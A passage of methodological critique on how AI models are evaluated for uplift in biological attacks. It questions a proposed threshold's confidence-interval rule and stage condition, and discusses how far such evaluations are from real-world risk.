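One lucky run can trigger the proposed rule, although Anterola and colleagues meant to prevent this. They require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, but with the method they chose, a single success always puts it there. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Requiring at least two successes, or a lower end above 5 percent, would provide the protection they want.

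They conclude that nobody can yet set a similar threshold in biology. Doing so would require a test that covers the whole sequence of an attack, that other groups have validated, and on which models haven't already reached the top score. No existing test meets all three conditions. For now, they describe a possible threshold, for which experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and many computer simulations would combine the estimates to reflect their uncertainty. The threshold could be met if at least a tenth of the simulations showed an overall gain above twofold, provided that the gain came from the hardest stages to pass.

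The last condition is stricter than the arithmetic requires. In Anterola and colleagues' formula, a gain at any stage raises the overall chance of success unless another stage is impossible. They argue that gains in planning and information leave that chance unchanged, but this holds only where attackers already pass the early stages almost every time.

Turner examines what biosecurity evaluations measure, and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk, in a broader review, a preprint from August 2026 that draws on hundreds of papers. Expert estimates could fill part of that gap. Cybersecurity specialists can already check their estimates against records of breaches and software flaws, but biologists have almost no attacks to compare theirs with, so even a careful panel could be badly wrong without anyone finding out.
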